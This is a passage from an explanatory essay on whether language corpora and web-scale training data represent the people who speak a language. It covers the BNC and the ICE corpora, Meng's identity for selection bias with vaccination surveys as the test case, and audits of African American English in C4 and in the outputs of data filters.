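| Whose language | published writers, as far as possible native speakers | 124 recruited adults and the people they talked to | adults educated in English |
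| Basis for the shares | averaged opinions of six scholars | equal targets for sex, age group and class | one design for every country |

Francis and Kucera (1964), in *Manual of Information*, explain how they built the Brown Corpus. They and four other scholars met at Brown University in February 1963 to draw up the categories, and all six suggested how many samples each category should have. Francis and Kucera averaged the suggestions and later adjusted a few of the averages. They then used random methods, chiefly a table of random numbers, to pick the texts and the page on which each sample starts.

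Francis and Kucera drew most categories of their corpus from two libraries in Providence, Rhode Island, and some of the hobby and popular magazines from a large second-hand shop in New York. They defined the population as prose printed in the United States in 1961, but much of the corpus samples what two libraries in one city had acquired. They also left out drama and any fiction that was more than half dialogue, so even written imitations of speech are scarce in it. They never offered the corpus as a picture of how Americans talk. They wrote that "standard" in its full title expressed a hope that researchers would use the same data for comparisons, and did not mean "standard English".

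To collect conversations for the BNC, the builders sampled people. Interviewers recruited 124 people aged 15 or over across the United Kingdom, who carried a tape recorder for two to seven days and tried to record every conversation. The builders aimed to recruit equal numbers of men and women, and equal numbers from each age group and each of four social classes. These equal numbers don't match the groups' shares of the population, so anyone who wants a figure for the whole country has to reweight the recordings.

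The result also missed the targets. Women's recordings supplied 58% of the words. Recruits from the highest class group supplied 32% and those from the lowest 15%. Love, Dembry and colleagues (2017), in *The Spoken BNC2014*, conclude that the builders put quantity first in practice, and think this was reasonable given the cost of collecting speech. The builders chose only the 124 recruits, whose daily lives determined who else was among the more than a thousand speakers in the corpus.

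A sample of this kind would contain hardly any lectures, trials or broadcasts, because few people produce them, even when many people listen to them. The builders therefore added another 6.2 million words from such settings, divided about equally among education, business, public life and leisure.

Love and colleagues built a successor from recordings made between 2012 and 2016, with 668 speakers and 11.5 million words. They took whatever recordings volunteers offered and advertised for speakers from underrepresented groups. The corpus has few speakers from Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which they accepted because other researchers had already published corpora from those places. This was sensible, but a system trained on this corpus alone will mostly imitate people from England, even if its developer calls it British.

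The International Corpus of English (ICE) is a family of corpora, built to a common plan by national teams, for comparing the Englishes of different countries, including Singapore, Sierra Leone and the United States. ICE admits speakers and writers aged 18 or over who were educated through English in the country concerned and were born there or moved there early. According to VARIENG, they must also have finished secondary school. These criteria avoid the problems with the term "native speaker" and include people who learned English in a classroom in Manila, but they exclude anyone who learned it only at work or in the market.

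The same rule selects very different people in different countries. Nearly all adults who grew up in Britain meet it. In Tanzania, English was the language of secondary and higher education, so only people who reached that level qualify. ICAME's *ICE EA*, the manual for the East African corpus, reports that ordinary people there speak Kiswahili, that some planned text types were hard to find, and that texts of 2,000 words were rare. The team also found that it could not treat written English from Kenya and Tanzania as one variety.

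Face-to-face conversations make up 90 of the 500 texts (18%) in each ICE corpus, while Biber estimates that they make up about 90% of the language people produce. ICE's designers acknowledge that the mix of speakers doesn't match the population. One reason they give is that women are less common in professions such as law and politics, so they produce less of the language in those fields. A corpus that samples parliamentary debates faithfully will reproduce any inequality in who gets to speak there.

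Sociolinguists have made little use of corpora like these. Kendall, in *Corpora from a sociolinguistic perspective*, thinks this is partly because the builders arrange their samples by register, which plays down differences between social groups. He doubts that even a corpus of more than 410 million words of American English could fully represent the country's ethnic diversity, and asks how anyone would measure that diversity.

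### Giving up on the population

Some corpus linguists concluded that balancing a corpus was not worth the effort. Sinclair had proposed a corpus so large and so regularly updated that nobody would need to balance it. Váradi repeats a story that Sinclair and an ally debated the matter in Oxford against Leech and Randolph Quirk, who defended balanced corpora, and that the audience sided with Sinclair.

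The web made this position much more attractive. In 2003, Adam Kilgarriff and Gregory Grefenstette suggested that linguists stop asking whether the web counts as a corpus and instead ask, "Is corpus x good for task y?" (quoted in *The 'body' and the 'web'*, a later review of the debate). In *Corpora*, a set of lecture slides from 2010, Kilgarriff argued more bluntly that a representative sample is impossible because nobody has defined the population. The web isn't representative, he wrote, "but nor is anything else", and he pointed out that the BNC has cake recipes but no car repair manuals. He conceded that the problem is more acute for the web, because users of the BNC at least know what is in it.

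The BNC cost over a million pounds, which Kilgarriff, Atkins and Rundell (2007) considered money well spent in 1990. By 2007, they thought the web was already meeting many of the same needs. They still wanted a reference corpus to be balanced, so they objected mainly to the expense of building one by hand.

Leech replied that representativeness is a matter of degree. Builders can get closer to it, and he saw no reason to abandon the aim just because nobody can achieve it perfectly. Even Sinclair (2004), in *Corpus and Text*, called the notion unsteady but unavoidable. Egbert, Biber and Gray try to make it steadier by asking separately how well the texts cover the kind of language the researcher wants to describe and whether there are enough of them to measure a given feature reliably. On this view, a corpus is representative only for a particular purpose, so the defenders' position is fairly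 close to that of Kilgarriff and Grefenstette.

Asking whether a corpus is good for a task works well for many tasks. The builder of a spelling checker can test whether it catches mistakes, and may not care whose text it learned from. But if the task is to write like people from Glasgow, nobody can judge a corpus without first deciding which people it should represent and in what situations. The task therefore requires defining the population, which Kilgarriff thought nobody could do.

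### Choosing by default

Builders of language models have mostly used whatever text they found on the web. In *Changing the World by Changing the Data*, Rogers (2021), a computational linguist, argues that they are still curating their data. Rogers uses "curation" for any choice about what a collection includes, whether it concerns what people say, how they say it or who is speaking, so taking whatever is easiest to get also counts. This is true more or less by definition, but it shows that a collection isn't neutral just because nobody thought about what to include.

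Rogers uses the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on articles that users of the discussion site Reddit had shared. She accepts these articles as a fair sample for studying those users' view of the world, but not for a general-purpose model, because Reddit users don't fairly represent the public. Even for studying Reddit users, the sample is limited. They mostly shared articles that other people had written, so the collection reflects what they chose to read and pass on much better than how they write.

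Yoav Goldberg, another computational linguist, objected to calls for curation, arguing that a model should sometimes reflect how people really use language, whatever anyone thinks of it. Rogers agrees, but replies that this takes more work on the data, because somebody has to check that the collection matches that use. She adds that the natural mixture is often not what a developer wants. Most everyday questions are about things like the time and the weather, and a system trained on those would be of little use for answering anything else. She calls it an empirical question whether choosing data carefully always works better than correcting a model afterwards. In every case, she asks for a record of whose language went into the data.

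An anonymous reviewer of Rogers's paper objected that training sets have become so large that they are no longer samples but "the entire data universe". This would be nearly true if the population were public web pages and the builders kept almost all of them. Rogers answers that it would be true of language in general only if the collection contained everything people say and write. It does not, because people have unequal access to technology and unequal means of protecting their privacy and copyright, and because platforms such as Facebook keep much of what their users write out of reach. Grieve and colleagues similarly argue that extra text helps a model mainly by adding kinds of language missing from its training data. Biber estimates that about nine tenths of the language people produce is conversation. Most conversation leaves no text behind, so if his estimate is even roughly right,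 a copy of the whole public web would still come almost entirely from the other tenth.

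## Why more online text does not cure self-selection

Developers who cannot get conversational data can usually collect more web pages. A larger collection averages out chance errors, but it does not correct for self-selection, which means that people are included because they chose to write online, not because a researcher drew them. Collecting more of their text teaches a developer more about how they write, but little about people who write rarely or never.

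### Counting tokens instead of people

The problem starts with how training scores a model. Suppose that at some point in a sentence, the writers of the training text chose a local word in a share p of cases and the standard word in the rest. The model gives the local word a probability q. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to whichever word the writer used, so its average score at this point is

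p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)

This is highest where its slope, p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), equals zero, which happens only at q = p. The model therefore does best when it gives the local word the same share that the writers did. The same is true of choices among more than two words.

If several groups wrote the text, the best the model can do is to match a mixture of them:

p = Σ w_g p_g

Here p_g is the probability in group g's text, and w_g is group g's share of the tokens. The group's share of the people does not appear in the formula. An invented language shows how much this can matter:

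| Invented numbers | Young city people | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Share of speakers | 20% | 80% |
| Share of tokens online | 90% | 10% |
| Uses of a local word per 1,000 words | 2 | 12 |

Suppose 20% of a group's speakers use a feature 2 times per 1,000 words and write 90% of the group's online text, while the other 80% use it 12 times per 1,000 words and write the remaining 10%. If every speaker counts equally, the group's rate is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 12 = 10 per 1,000 words. For a model trained on the online text, the rate that best fits this text is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12 = 3. With ten times as much text in the same proportions, the best-fitting rate is still 3, and the model will probably get closer to it.

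The preceding words can also change the weights a model uses. If a prompt opens with a phrase that the larger group uses nine times as often as the young city people do, the two groups are equally common among texts containing that phrase, since 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 × 9. The best rate for what follows is then 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 12 = 7. A well-chosen prompt can therefore undo part of the imbalance. But many requests contain no such clue, and a prompt can't recover the speech of people who left no text.

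### Who writes the web

Web text seldom comes with information about its writers, so it is hard to measure what share of the tokens each group wrote. But surveys do show how many people who know a language write little of it online.

About 6.3 billion people, 76% of the world's population, use the internet in 2026, according to the United Nations agency for digital technologies (ITU 2026). The other 2 billion live disproportionately in poorer countries and rural areas. Internet use is 93% in high-income countries compared with 32% in low-income ones, and 82% in towns compared with 63% in the countryside. It is 86% among people aged 15 to 24 and 74% among everyone else. The gap between men (79%) and women (74%) is smaller. Most speakers of a language used by farmers in a poor country may be offline. The old dialect surveys had roughly the opposite bias because they sought out elderly villagers.

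In *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models*, Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues (2024) argue that internet access tends to reinforce existing hierarchies, and that the growth of data has not made its coverage of people more equal. They note that English is the first language of about 5% of the world's people but makes up 44.9% of online content. Unequal access doesn't explain the whole gap, because part of it comes from people who write English as a second language. A Moroccan who posts in English or French, for example, adds no Darija text to the web.

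Many people who are online write very little. In Britain, 49% of adult social media users post, share or comment, according to *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), a summary of surveys by Ofcom, the country's communications regulator. The figure was 61% in 2024, though a change of method makes the trend uncertain. Some people Ofcom interviewed had stopped posting, and others preferred posts that disappear after a while, which a later web crawl would miss.

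People who do post vary widely in how much they post. In *How U.S. Adults Use TikTok*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater (2024) found that about half of U.S. adults on TikTok had never posted a video, while the most active quarter of users made 98% of the public videos. The posting counts come from the 869 people, out of 2,745 surveyed, who volunteered their account names, so the sample is itself self-selected. Pew found almost the same pattern on Twitter in 2021, with 25% of American users posting 97% of the tweets, as reported in The Star's *On Twitter, a minority of users are responsible for the majority* (2021).

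Wikipedia is a common source of training text, and few people write it. Seets, Lieb and Smith (2026), in *Wikipedia at 25*, report just over 600,000 active users, meaning account holders who made at least one edit in the past 30 days. Just under half of them work on the English edition, and the rest cover more than 300 other languages. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia is missing people and perspectives* (2025) cites a survey by the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts the site, in which only 14% of editors identified as women. The work may also be concentrating among fewer people. The Signpost (2026), the newspaper of Wikipedia's volunteers, reports that new registrations fell by 36% between 2016 and 2025 while the number of edits rose by 37%.

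Programs write some of the text online. Bots made nearly 40% of Wikipedia's edits in 2024. The Wikipedia edition in Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines, has more articles than any edition except the English one, although it has relatively few active users. Seets and colleagues attribute the number of articles to programs such as Lsjbot, which the linguist Sverker Johansson built to create articles in Cebuano and Swedish. A model that learned its Cebuano mainly from Wikipedia would largely be imitating Johansson's program.

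A model trained mostly on text from a few heavy posters will still get a feature rate about right if those people talk like everyone else. Bestvater reports that men and women, and people with more and less education, were about equally likely to have ever posted on TikTok. This is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison doesn't show who posts most or how any of them talk.

### The cost of a slight lean

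A result from statistics shows how large the resulting error will be. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact expression for the gap between a sample's average and its population's average. Give every person in the population a value G, such as how often they use the local word, and a marker R, which is 1 if they are in the sample and 0 if they aren't. Let f be the fraction of the population in the sample. The sample average is then the population average of R × G, divided by f, so

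error = avg(RG)/f − avg(G) = [avg(RG) − f × avg(G)] / f

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of R and G, which equals their correlation ρ times their two standard deviations. The standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), and σ stands for that of G. Dividing by f gives Meng's identity:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

This formula follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any sample, random or not. The correlation ρ is positive if people with high values are more likely to be in the sample. The middle term shrinks as the sample covers more of the population, and σ measures how much people differ. Random sampling works because it keeps ρ very close to zero.

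To put the error in familiar terms, Meng asks how large a random sample would typically be this far off. A random sample of n people from a large population has an average squared error of about σ²/n. Setting this equal to the square of the error above and solving for n gives the effective sample size:

n_eff = f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

Suppose a language has 30 million speakers, 1% of them write online, and the correlation is 0.005. Then n_eff = 0.01 / (0.99 × 0.000025), or about 404. The 300,000 writers carry roughly as much information about the average as 400 speakers drawn at random.

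If half of all speakers have some habit of speech, a correlation of only 0.005 between having the habit and writing online means that about 1.05% of people with the habit write online, compared with 0.95% of people without it. The habit then turns up in 52.5% of the writers instead of 50%. An error of 2.5 percentage points would often be tolerable, but a random sample of 300,000 would usually be off by only about a tenth of a point. Anyone who calculated a margin of error from the number of writers would therefore be far too confident.

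A correlation of 0.005 is realistic for opinion polls. Meng estimated a correlation of about this size for a large survey before the 2016 election, in which Trump voters were slightly less likely to take part. For features of speech it could easily be larger, because age, region and schooling affect both how people talk and whether they write online. If people with the habit were three times as likely to write as people without it, the correlation would be about 0.05, and the 300,000 writers would give an estimate only about as accurate as a random sample of four people.

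Recruiting more writers may not help. Suppose a tenth of the speakers, 3 million people, now write online, and the bias is the same as before, so that 10.5% of those with the habit write and 9.5% of the others do. The habit still turns up in 52.5% of writers, so the 3 million are still about as informative as a random sample of 400. The estimate improves if the newcomers differ from the people who were already writing, or if nearly everyone joins in. *Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a blog post on Meng's result, says that a 99% sample would have almost no error even with somewhat biased selection, but that even a small bias is very hard to overcome with a smaller sample.

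A larger number of speakers doesn't help either. With f at 1% and ρ at 0.005, 3 million writers from a language of 300 million are also only as informative as a random sample of 404. Compared with a random sample of equal size, the error therefore grows with the square root of the population, which Meng calls the Law of Large Populations. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) checked for this pattern in a poll on the 2024 US election. The error in Trump's share stayed within the usual margin in states with small samples, such as Vermont and Wyoming, but exceeded ten standard deviations in California and Texas. The errors for Harris followed the pattern less clearly.

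The calculations so far count each writer once, but a model trains on tokens, so people who write more have more influence. Meng's version of the identity for weighted averages can account for this by using the amount each person writes as the weight. It replaces (1 − f)/f with (1 − f + CV²)/f, where CV is the standard deviation of the writers' output divided by its mean. If a quarter of the writers supply 98% of the text, as with TikTok videos, CV² is at least 2.84. At a correlation of 0.005 between how people speak and how much they write, this lowers the effective sample size from 404 to about 104.

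### A test with vaccination surveys

A developer can't calculate ρ from the collected text alone, because it includes only people who wrote something. The developer also needs to know the true average from an outside source. Pollsters get it from the election result, and during the Covid-19 pandemic researchers could compare vaccination surveys with official counts of doses.

*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys of American adults with figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

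| Survey | Respondents | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | about 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | about 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

In April, the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses had an effective sample size of less than 10, yet the survey's reported margin of error was too small to see on a graph.

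The surveys recruited people differently. Facebook invited its active users, and the Census Bureau invited households for which it had a mobile number or email address, about 81% of its list. Ipsos recruited by post and gave tablets to people without internet access at home. Only 21 such people were in its survey of late March, but leaving them out raised its estimate of vaccination by half a percentage point, in the wrong direction. Bradley and colleagues note that such a small group can't explain most of the difference between the surveys. Small surveys can also be inaccurate, since two of three others that they checked missed the CDC figure.

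*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply in defence of the Facebook survey, accepts that the survey overestimated vaccination. It argues that the designers built the survey to detect local changes quickly, such as a sudden rise in symptoms, and that for purposes like deciding where to send resources, its effective sample size is in the thousands or more. This is a fair point, and it applies to language too. A web collection that gives the wrong frequency for a word may still show that the word is spreading. But trends are accurate only if the bias stays steady, and the errors in the vaccination figures grew from a few percentage points in January to double digits in May.

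### What reweighting can repair

The usual remedy for an unrepresentative sample is to reweight it, counting underrepresented people more heavily. A group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the sample. In the invented language, text by young city people gets a weight of 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, and text by everyone else gets 0.8/0.1, or 8. This corrects the proportions, and the model's best rate returns to 10 per 1,000 words. A developer can apply these weights by showing the model each passage of the scarcer text 36 times as often as each passage by young city people.

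Reweighting makes estimates less precise. The survey statistician Leslie Kish measured this loss by dividing the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. For 1,000 equally long texts in the invented language, 900 of them by young city people, the result is about 155, so the reweighted collection is as precise as 155 texts with equal weights. A model trained on the same few texts dozens of times may also begin to memorise them. Kish's number does not measure the bias that remains after reweighting, as *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out, so it can be high even when the estimate is badly wrong.

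Reweighting also requires knowing who wrote what. On TikTok, 70% of American adult users have left their profile description blank, according to Bestvater. A developer could guess writers' backgrounds from their language, but then a villager who uses standard spelling would count as a city person, and the "village" text would look more local than village writing is.

Even perfect records would not bring back people who never write. In theory, a person's weight is 1 divided by their chance of being in the sample, and for these people the chance is zero. Reweighting lets writers from the same group stand in for them, which assumes that the two speak alike. Suppose that in the larger group of the invented language only one person in ten writes online, and that 12 per 1,000 is the rate of those who do. The others use the local word 20 times per 1,000 words. The true average is then

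0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × (0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 20) ≈ 15.8

The reweighted collection still gives 10, and no choice of weights for the two groups could raise it above 12.

Labov's work in Harlem found differences in grammar between the Thunderbirds and the boys who belonged to no group. Weights based on age, sex, ethnicity and address would not distinguish between them.

The Census survey's estimate of vaccination was still more than ten points too high in late May, even though it was weighted for education and race. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted the March Axios-Ipsos answers by age and gender alone, the variables they say Facebook used. The resulting estimate was 2 points too high, while Facebook's own was 11 points too high. Most of the difference therefore came from something other than the weights. Recruitment is the most likely explanation, though the two surveys also worded their questions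 differently.

Meng accepts that reweighting often reduces error, but objects to relying on it when nobody knows how people came to be in the data. It is more reliable when researchers know the true value of at least one quantity. From June 2021 another American survey, the AP-NORC panel, adjusted its weights until its vaccination rate matched the CDC's. A developer with recordings of a random sample of speakers could similarly adjust the training mixture until the rate of one feature matched the sample's. The rates of other features might still be wrong, because each feature correlates differently with who writes. The same collection may be as informative as a random sample of thousands of speakers for one feature and of four speakers for another.

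### Speakers who change with the setting

Vaccination suits this kind of analysis because a person has either had the injection or not, regardless of who asks. Meng's identity measures selection only if the recorded values can be trusted. He writes that the problem becomes much harder if people's answers differ from their behavior, and that solving it then takes real knowledge of the subject.

How often a speaker uses a dialect feature depends on the register as well as on who the speaker is, as with the *r* of Labov's New Yorkers. Someone who uses a local word all day at home may avoid it in a product review, and someone else may use it far more in posts, for comic effect, than in conversation. Web text therefore doesn't show how often either of them says the word. A survey researcher who suspects that people without internet access differ can send them tablets and ask them the same question,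 as Ipsos did. But giving a tablet to a farmer who has never written his dialect would produce a sample of his first attempts at writing it, not of his usual speech.

If every speaker of the invented language wrote online in equal amounts, f would be 1, and the identity would give zero error for how the population writes online. The model's rate for dinner conversation could still be far off, and reweighting the speakers would not correct it.

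## What audits of training corpora find

Researchers can also examine a training corpus directly by counting how many of its documents are in a given group's language. Identifying those documents is harder than counting them, because web pages seldom identify their writers. Most of the evidence concerns African American English (AAE), and nearly all the counts rely on one program that infers from a text's words whether it is AAE.

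### Counting AAE in twelve corpora

In an early audit, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a collection of 365 million English web pages on which Google trained its T5 models. C4's builders started from an April 2019 snapshot by Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the web, and discarded pages that failed a series of tests. Dodge and colleagues estimated that 0.07% of the remaining pages were in African American English (AAE) and 97.8% in what they call White-aligned English. They also found that 51.3% of a sample of pages were on servers in the United States. Nigeria had 0.03% as many pages as the United States, despite its tens of millions of English speakers. Server location is weak evidence of where writers come from, since a Nigerian company can rent an American server. The largest single source was Google's patent site. More than a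 tenth of the patents came from offices that require a language other than English, so much of the English in those patents was probably machine-translated.

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, extended the count to 12 mostly English corpora that anyone can download. They used the same classifier as Dodge and colleagues, and counted a document as AAE if AAE was the most likely of the classifier's four categories. They analysed samples of the four largest corpora.

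| Corpus | Documents | Share classed as AAE |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.8 billion | 0.0009% |
| RedPajama | 968 million | 0.007% |
| OpenWebText | 8 million | 0.03% |
| C4 | 365 million | 0.07% |
| Dolma | 2.5 billion | 0.12% |
| RedPajama-v2 | 20.8 billion | 0.18% |

FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only pages that a program rates as educational, has the lowest share, but Deas and colleagues treat it as a baseline and give RedPajama's 0.007% as their headline minimum. RedPajama-v2, which is lightly filtered, has the highest share.

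Deas and colleagues conclude that every corpus underrepresents AAE compared with the US population. The shares are tiny, but comparing them with the roughly one in eight Americans who are Black isn't quite right, because many Black Americans don't speak AAE, and many who do will write standard English on a public web page. Nobody knows what share of pages would be in AAE if every American wrote the same amount online. AAE clearly makes up a far smaller share of the corpora than of American conversation, but it is less clear that its share is smaller than in what Americans write on the web.

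### A dialect defined by neighbourhood

The classifier comes from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016). The researchers wanted to find AAE on Twitter without searching for words they already associated with it. They took 59.2 million geotagged tweets sent by 2.8 million users in 2013 and looked up the census block group each tweet came from, an area that usually has 600 to 3,000 residents. For each user, they averaged the percentages of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian residents across the user's tweets. A user who tweeted only from places that were 60% Black would get 0.6 for Black, whatever the user's own race. They call this a "rough proxy" for the demographics of the author and the neighbourhood.

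Next, a statistical model built a word list for each of the four categories. It assigned every word of every tweet to one category, then went through the words again and again, revising each assignment. The probability of assigning a word w in a message m to category k is proportional to

(N_wk + β/V) / (N_k + β) × (N_mk + απ_k) / (N_m + α)

The first fraction measures how common the word is in category k's list so far. N_wk is the number of times the model has assigned that word to k, N_k is the total number of words assigned to k, and β/V is a small constant that prevents zeros. The second fraction combines the rest of the message with the census. N_m is the number of other words in the message, N_mk is how many of them are assigned to k, and π_k is the user's census figure.

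Blodgett and colleagues set α to 10, which gives the census figure the weight of ten words, about the length of a typical tweet in their data. Suppose a tweet has nine other words, three of them assigned to the Black category. If the user's census figure is 0.6, the second fraction is (3 + 6) / (9 + 10), or 0.47. If the figure is 0.1, the fraction is 0.21. A message's AAE score is the share of its words that end up in the Black category. *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017), which uses the same tweets, explains that a score can be high because of where the user lives or because the message contains many words found only on that category's list.

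The method worked well on tweets. Of 31 spellings that earlier research had linked to AAE pronunciation, such as *iont* for "I don't", 30 were at least as common in the Black category's list as in the others. Users with high AAE scores also used three well-known constructions, including the habitual *be* in "I be tripping", about 9 to 14 times as often as users with high white scores.

But an audit that uses this classifier inherits its definition of the group. In effect, AAE becomes the words that were more common in geotagged tweets from Black neighbourhoods in 2013 than in those from elsewhere. These words reflect favourite topics as well as dialect. The model also scores each word separately, so it cannot detect a missing *is*, one of the features that distinguished Labov's Thunderbirds from other boys in their building. Web pages have no coordinates, so an audit of the web has to rely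 on the word lists alone.

Later researchers have sometimes treated the proxy as a fact about the writers. *Artificial Impressions* (2025) tests how language models judge people by their writing. It takes 200 tweets from each of two groups in Blodgett and colleagues' collection "to ensure all texts are written by real AAL and WME-speakers", meaning speakers of AAE and of white mainstream English. People wrote the tweets, which is an advantage over artificial examples, but nobody asked them which variety they speak.

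### Three speakers check the results

Deas and colleagues tested the classifier on web text. Three native speakers of AAE with training in linguistics reviewed 1,054 texts from C4 that the classifier had picked out and judged whether each contained identifiable features of AAE.

| Classifier's probability of AAE | Documents in C4 | Texts in which annotators found AAE features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
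| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| above 0.9 | 120 | 23.0% |

The last column falls by almost half, but it would rise if the classifier worked on web pages. The top and bottom rows are each based on roughly 100 texts, so chance alone would rarely produce such a gap.

Many of the rejected documents were lists of search terms and of artists such as Lil Wayne. These lists may have scored highest because they contain few words such as "the" and "you", which all four categories share and which pull the score of an ordinary sentence in any dialect towards the middle. Blodgett and colleagues had seen a milder version of this on Twitter, where the three constructions were most frequent at scores of 0.7 to 0.8 and became rarer above that. They suggested that this was because the highest-scoring tweets were shorter.

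The classifier also mislabeled text in other varieties as AAE, including a passage in Hawaiian Creole.

These errors make the counts less reliable, but they don't show whether the true share of AAE is higher or lower. The five rows add up to about 60,000 documents, while Deas and colleagues count 280,604 AAE documents in C4. The rest must have scored below 0.5 for AAE, even though it was still the most likely of the four categories, and the annotators judged none of them. The annotators also saw no pages that the classifier had placed in another category, so nobody knows how much AAE it missed. It would probably miss a long article in standard English that quotes an AAE speaker at length.

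The annotators' own judgements need checking too. Deas and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

An agreement score of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. With four-point ratings reduced to yes or no, the annotators' agreement was 0.75 on whether a text had AAE features, 0.62 on whether a native speaker probably wrote it, and 0.58 on whether a human wrote it. The score for AAE features is based on an average of only about 40 texts per pair of annotators, but it is good enough to take the declining column in the table seriously.

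The three annotators agreed far less on whether a text would be appropriate for a language model to produce (kappa 0.19) and whether it reinforced stereotypes (kappa −0.02), with each figure based on about 14 texts per pair of annotators. Deas and colleagues report that 28.9% of the AAE texts in C4 were inappropriate and 24.5% stereotyped. With so little agreement, these percentages reflect the three annotators' attitudes more than the texts themselves. Deas and colleagues take the disagreement as a reason to involve more AAE speakers, which seems right.

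### Lyrics and corporate accounts

Even documents with real AAE features may be poor evidence of how AAE speakers talk. The annotators thought that 51% of such texts in C4 were unlikely to be by a native speaker, and that most of these were not by a human. The others included posts from forums and corporate social media accounts, one of which urged readers to "Ball out by clicking the link below". Some of the 51% may have been misjudged, since annotators in an earlier study judged 21% of genuine AAE texts to be unnatural or not by a human.

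Song lyrics are another source. About 12% of the C4 documents that the classifier labelled AAE share a run of at least eight tokens with a hip-hop lyric. Deas and colleagues consider this a minimum, because their collection of lyrics is incomplete and different spellings hide some matches. But eight tokens may be just a common phrase, so some matches are probably coincidences.

Many lyrics are by AAE speakers, so the objection to using them is about register. A model that learned AAE from songs could get the dialect right and still sound as if it were performing. This would matter less if the corpora also contained plenty of ordinary AAE conversation, but Deas and colleagues note that transcripts of such conversation are rare online.

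### What the filters remove

C4's builders discarded every page containing a word from a list of "bad" words, which someone had compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them. Dodge and colleagues found that this blocklist removed 42% of pages classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of White-aligned pages. Only about 31% of a sample of the discarded pages fell into largely sexual groups, while others concerned medicine or law.

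The counts by Deas and colleagues imply a similar loss of 37% for AAE, but they aren't independent confirmation because both teams used the same classifier. Some of the blocked words are also common in the tweets the classifier was trained on, so the same word can raise a page's AAE score and get the page deleted. The loss could therefore include many pages of lyrics or spam. But the blocklist also changed the mix of grammar. Of 17 AAE constructions that another program looked for, omission of *is* or *are* was the most frequent before the blocklist and much less prominent after it. A model trained on C4 would therefore learn from AAE in which one of its best-known features is less common.

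Other filters try to measure quality. OpenAI built one for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. The company trained a program to distinguish Wikipedia, books and articles popular on Reddit from ordinary web pages, and then favoured pages that resembled the first group. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's description and ran it on articles from American high school newspapers. The filter gave higher scores to articles from larger schools and from schools in richer, more educated and more urban areas.

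Each school or area characteristic had a small effect. A doubling of local house prices was associated with a score only one percentage point higher, as was a 17-point rise in the share of adults with degrees. Together, all these characteristics explained 14% of the variation between schools. Subject mattered much more, at least among opinion pieces, where articles about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food. Articles that used "I" or "you" scored 5 points lower, which suggests that the filter also penalises conversational writing.

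The filter's scores also did not match several other measures of quality. It scored reliable and unreliable news sources about equally, and it ranked Pulitzer-winning poetry and drama below fan fiction. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that no corpus is truly general-purpose, because any choice of what counts as good text favours some people's language.

The earlier study had to infer students' backgrounds from their schools' addresses. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) used what writers said about themselves. It tested ten filters on 10.3 million websites with an "about" page. All ten were more likely to keep pages by individuals than pages by organisations, although the researchers had expected the filters to favour organisations' polished writing. The quality filters again selected largely by subject, and pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly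 lower.

Lucy and colleagues found that geography made the most difference to what a filter removed when the filter was meant only to detect English. One such filter removed pages associated with Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages associated with Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages mixed English with another language, and others were in English but full of local names. The bias against Asian pages remained after the researchers accounted for subject and length.

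The data Lucy and colleagues used is also self-selected. It leaves out people who only comment on other people's posts, since they have no "about" page. The researchers did not study race or gender, which few people mention on such pages.

Corpus builders have since moved to newer filters, many of which rely on language models. FineWeb-Edu's filter was trained on ratings of educational value by Meta's Llama 3. African American English (AAE) makes up 0.03% of FineWeb, the same team's corpus without this filter, which is over thirty times its share of FineWeb-Edu. Part of the difference may be a real gain in quality, since an educational filter should remove lists of rappers' names.

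Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters, most of them recent, on documents from RedPajama-v2, and found that 13 gave lower average scores to AAE than to white mainstream English. This result is weaker than it looks, because they counted documents as AAE if their probability of being AAE was at least 0.8. In C4, their annotators had found AAE features in fewer than a third of such texts, so the filters may have been rejecting spam.

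A second test avoids the problem by using AAE from known sources. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep transcripts of recorded speech than lyrics or tweets. Deas and colleagues infer that the choice of sources may matter more than filtering, because filters can only keep transcripts that have already been collected.

*SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a new corpus of Somali, still uses Wikipedia as a standard, scoring pages by how many of their five-letter sequences also occur in a sample of Wikipedia. A native speaker judged all 20 documents in a random sample to be well-formed Somali. But the corpus covers only standard Somali and leaves out Maay Maay, a variety that its language detector can't handle. Checking whether the included text is well-formed doesn't detect that omission.

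### Whose speech of 1913?

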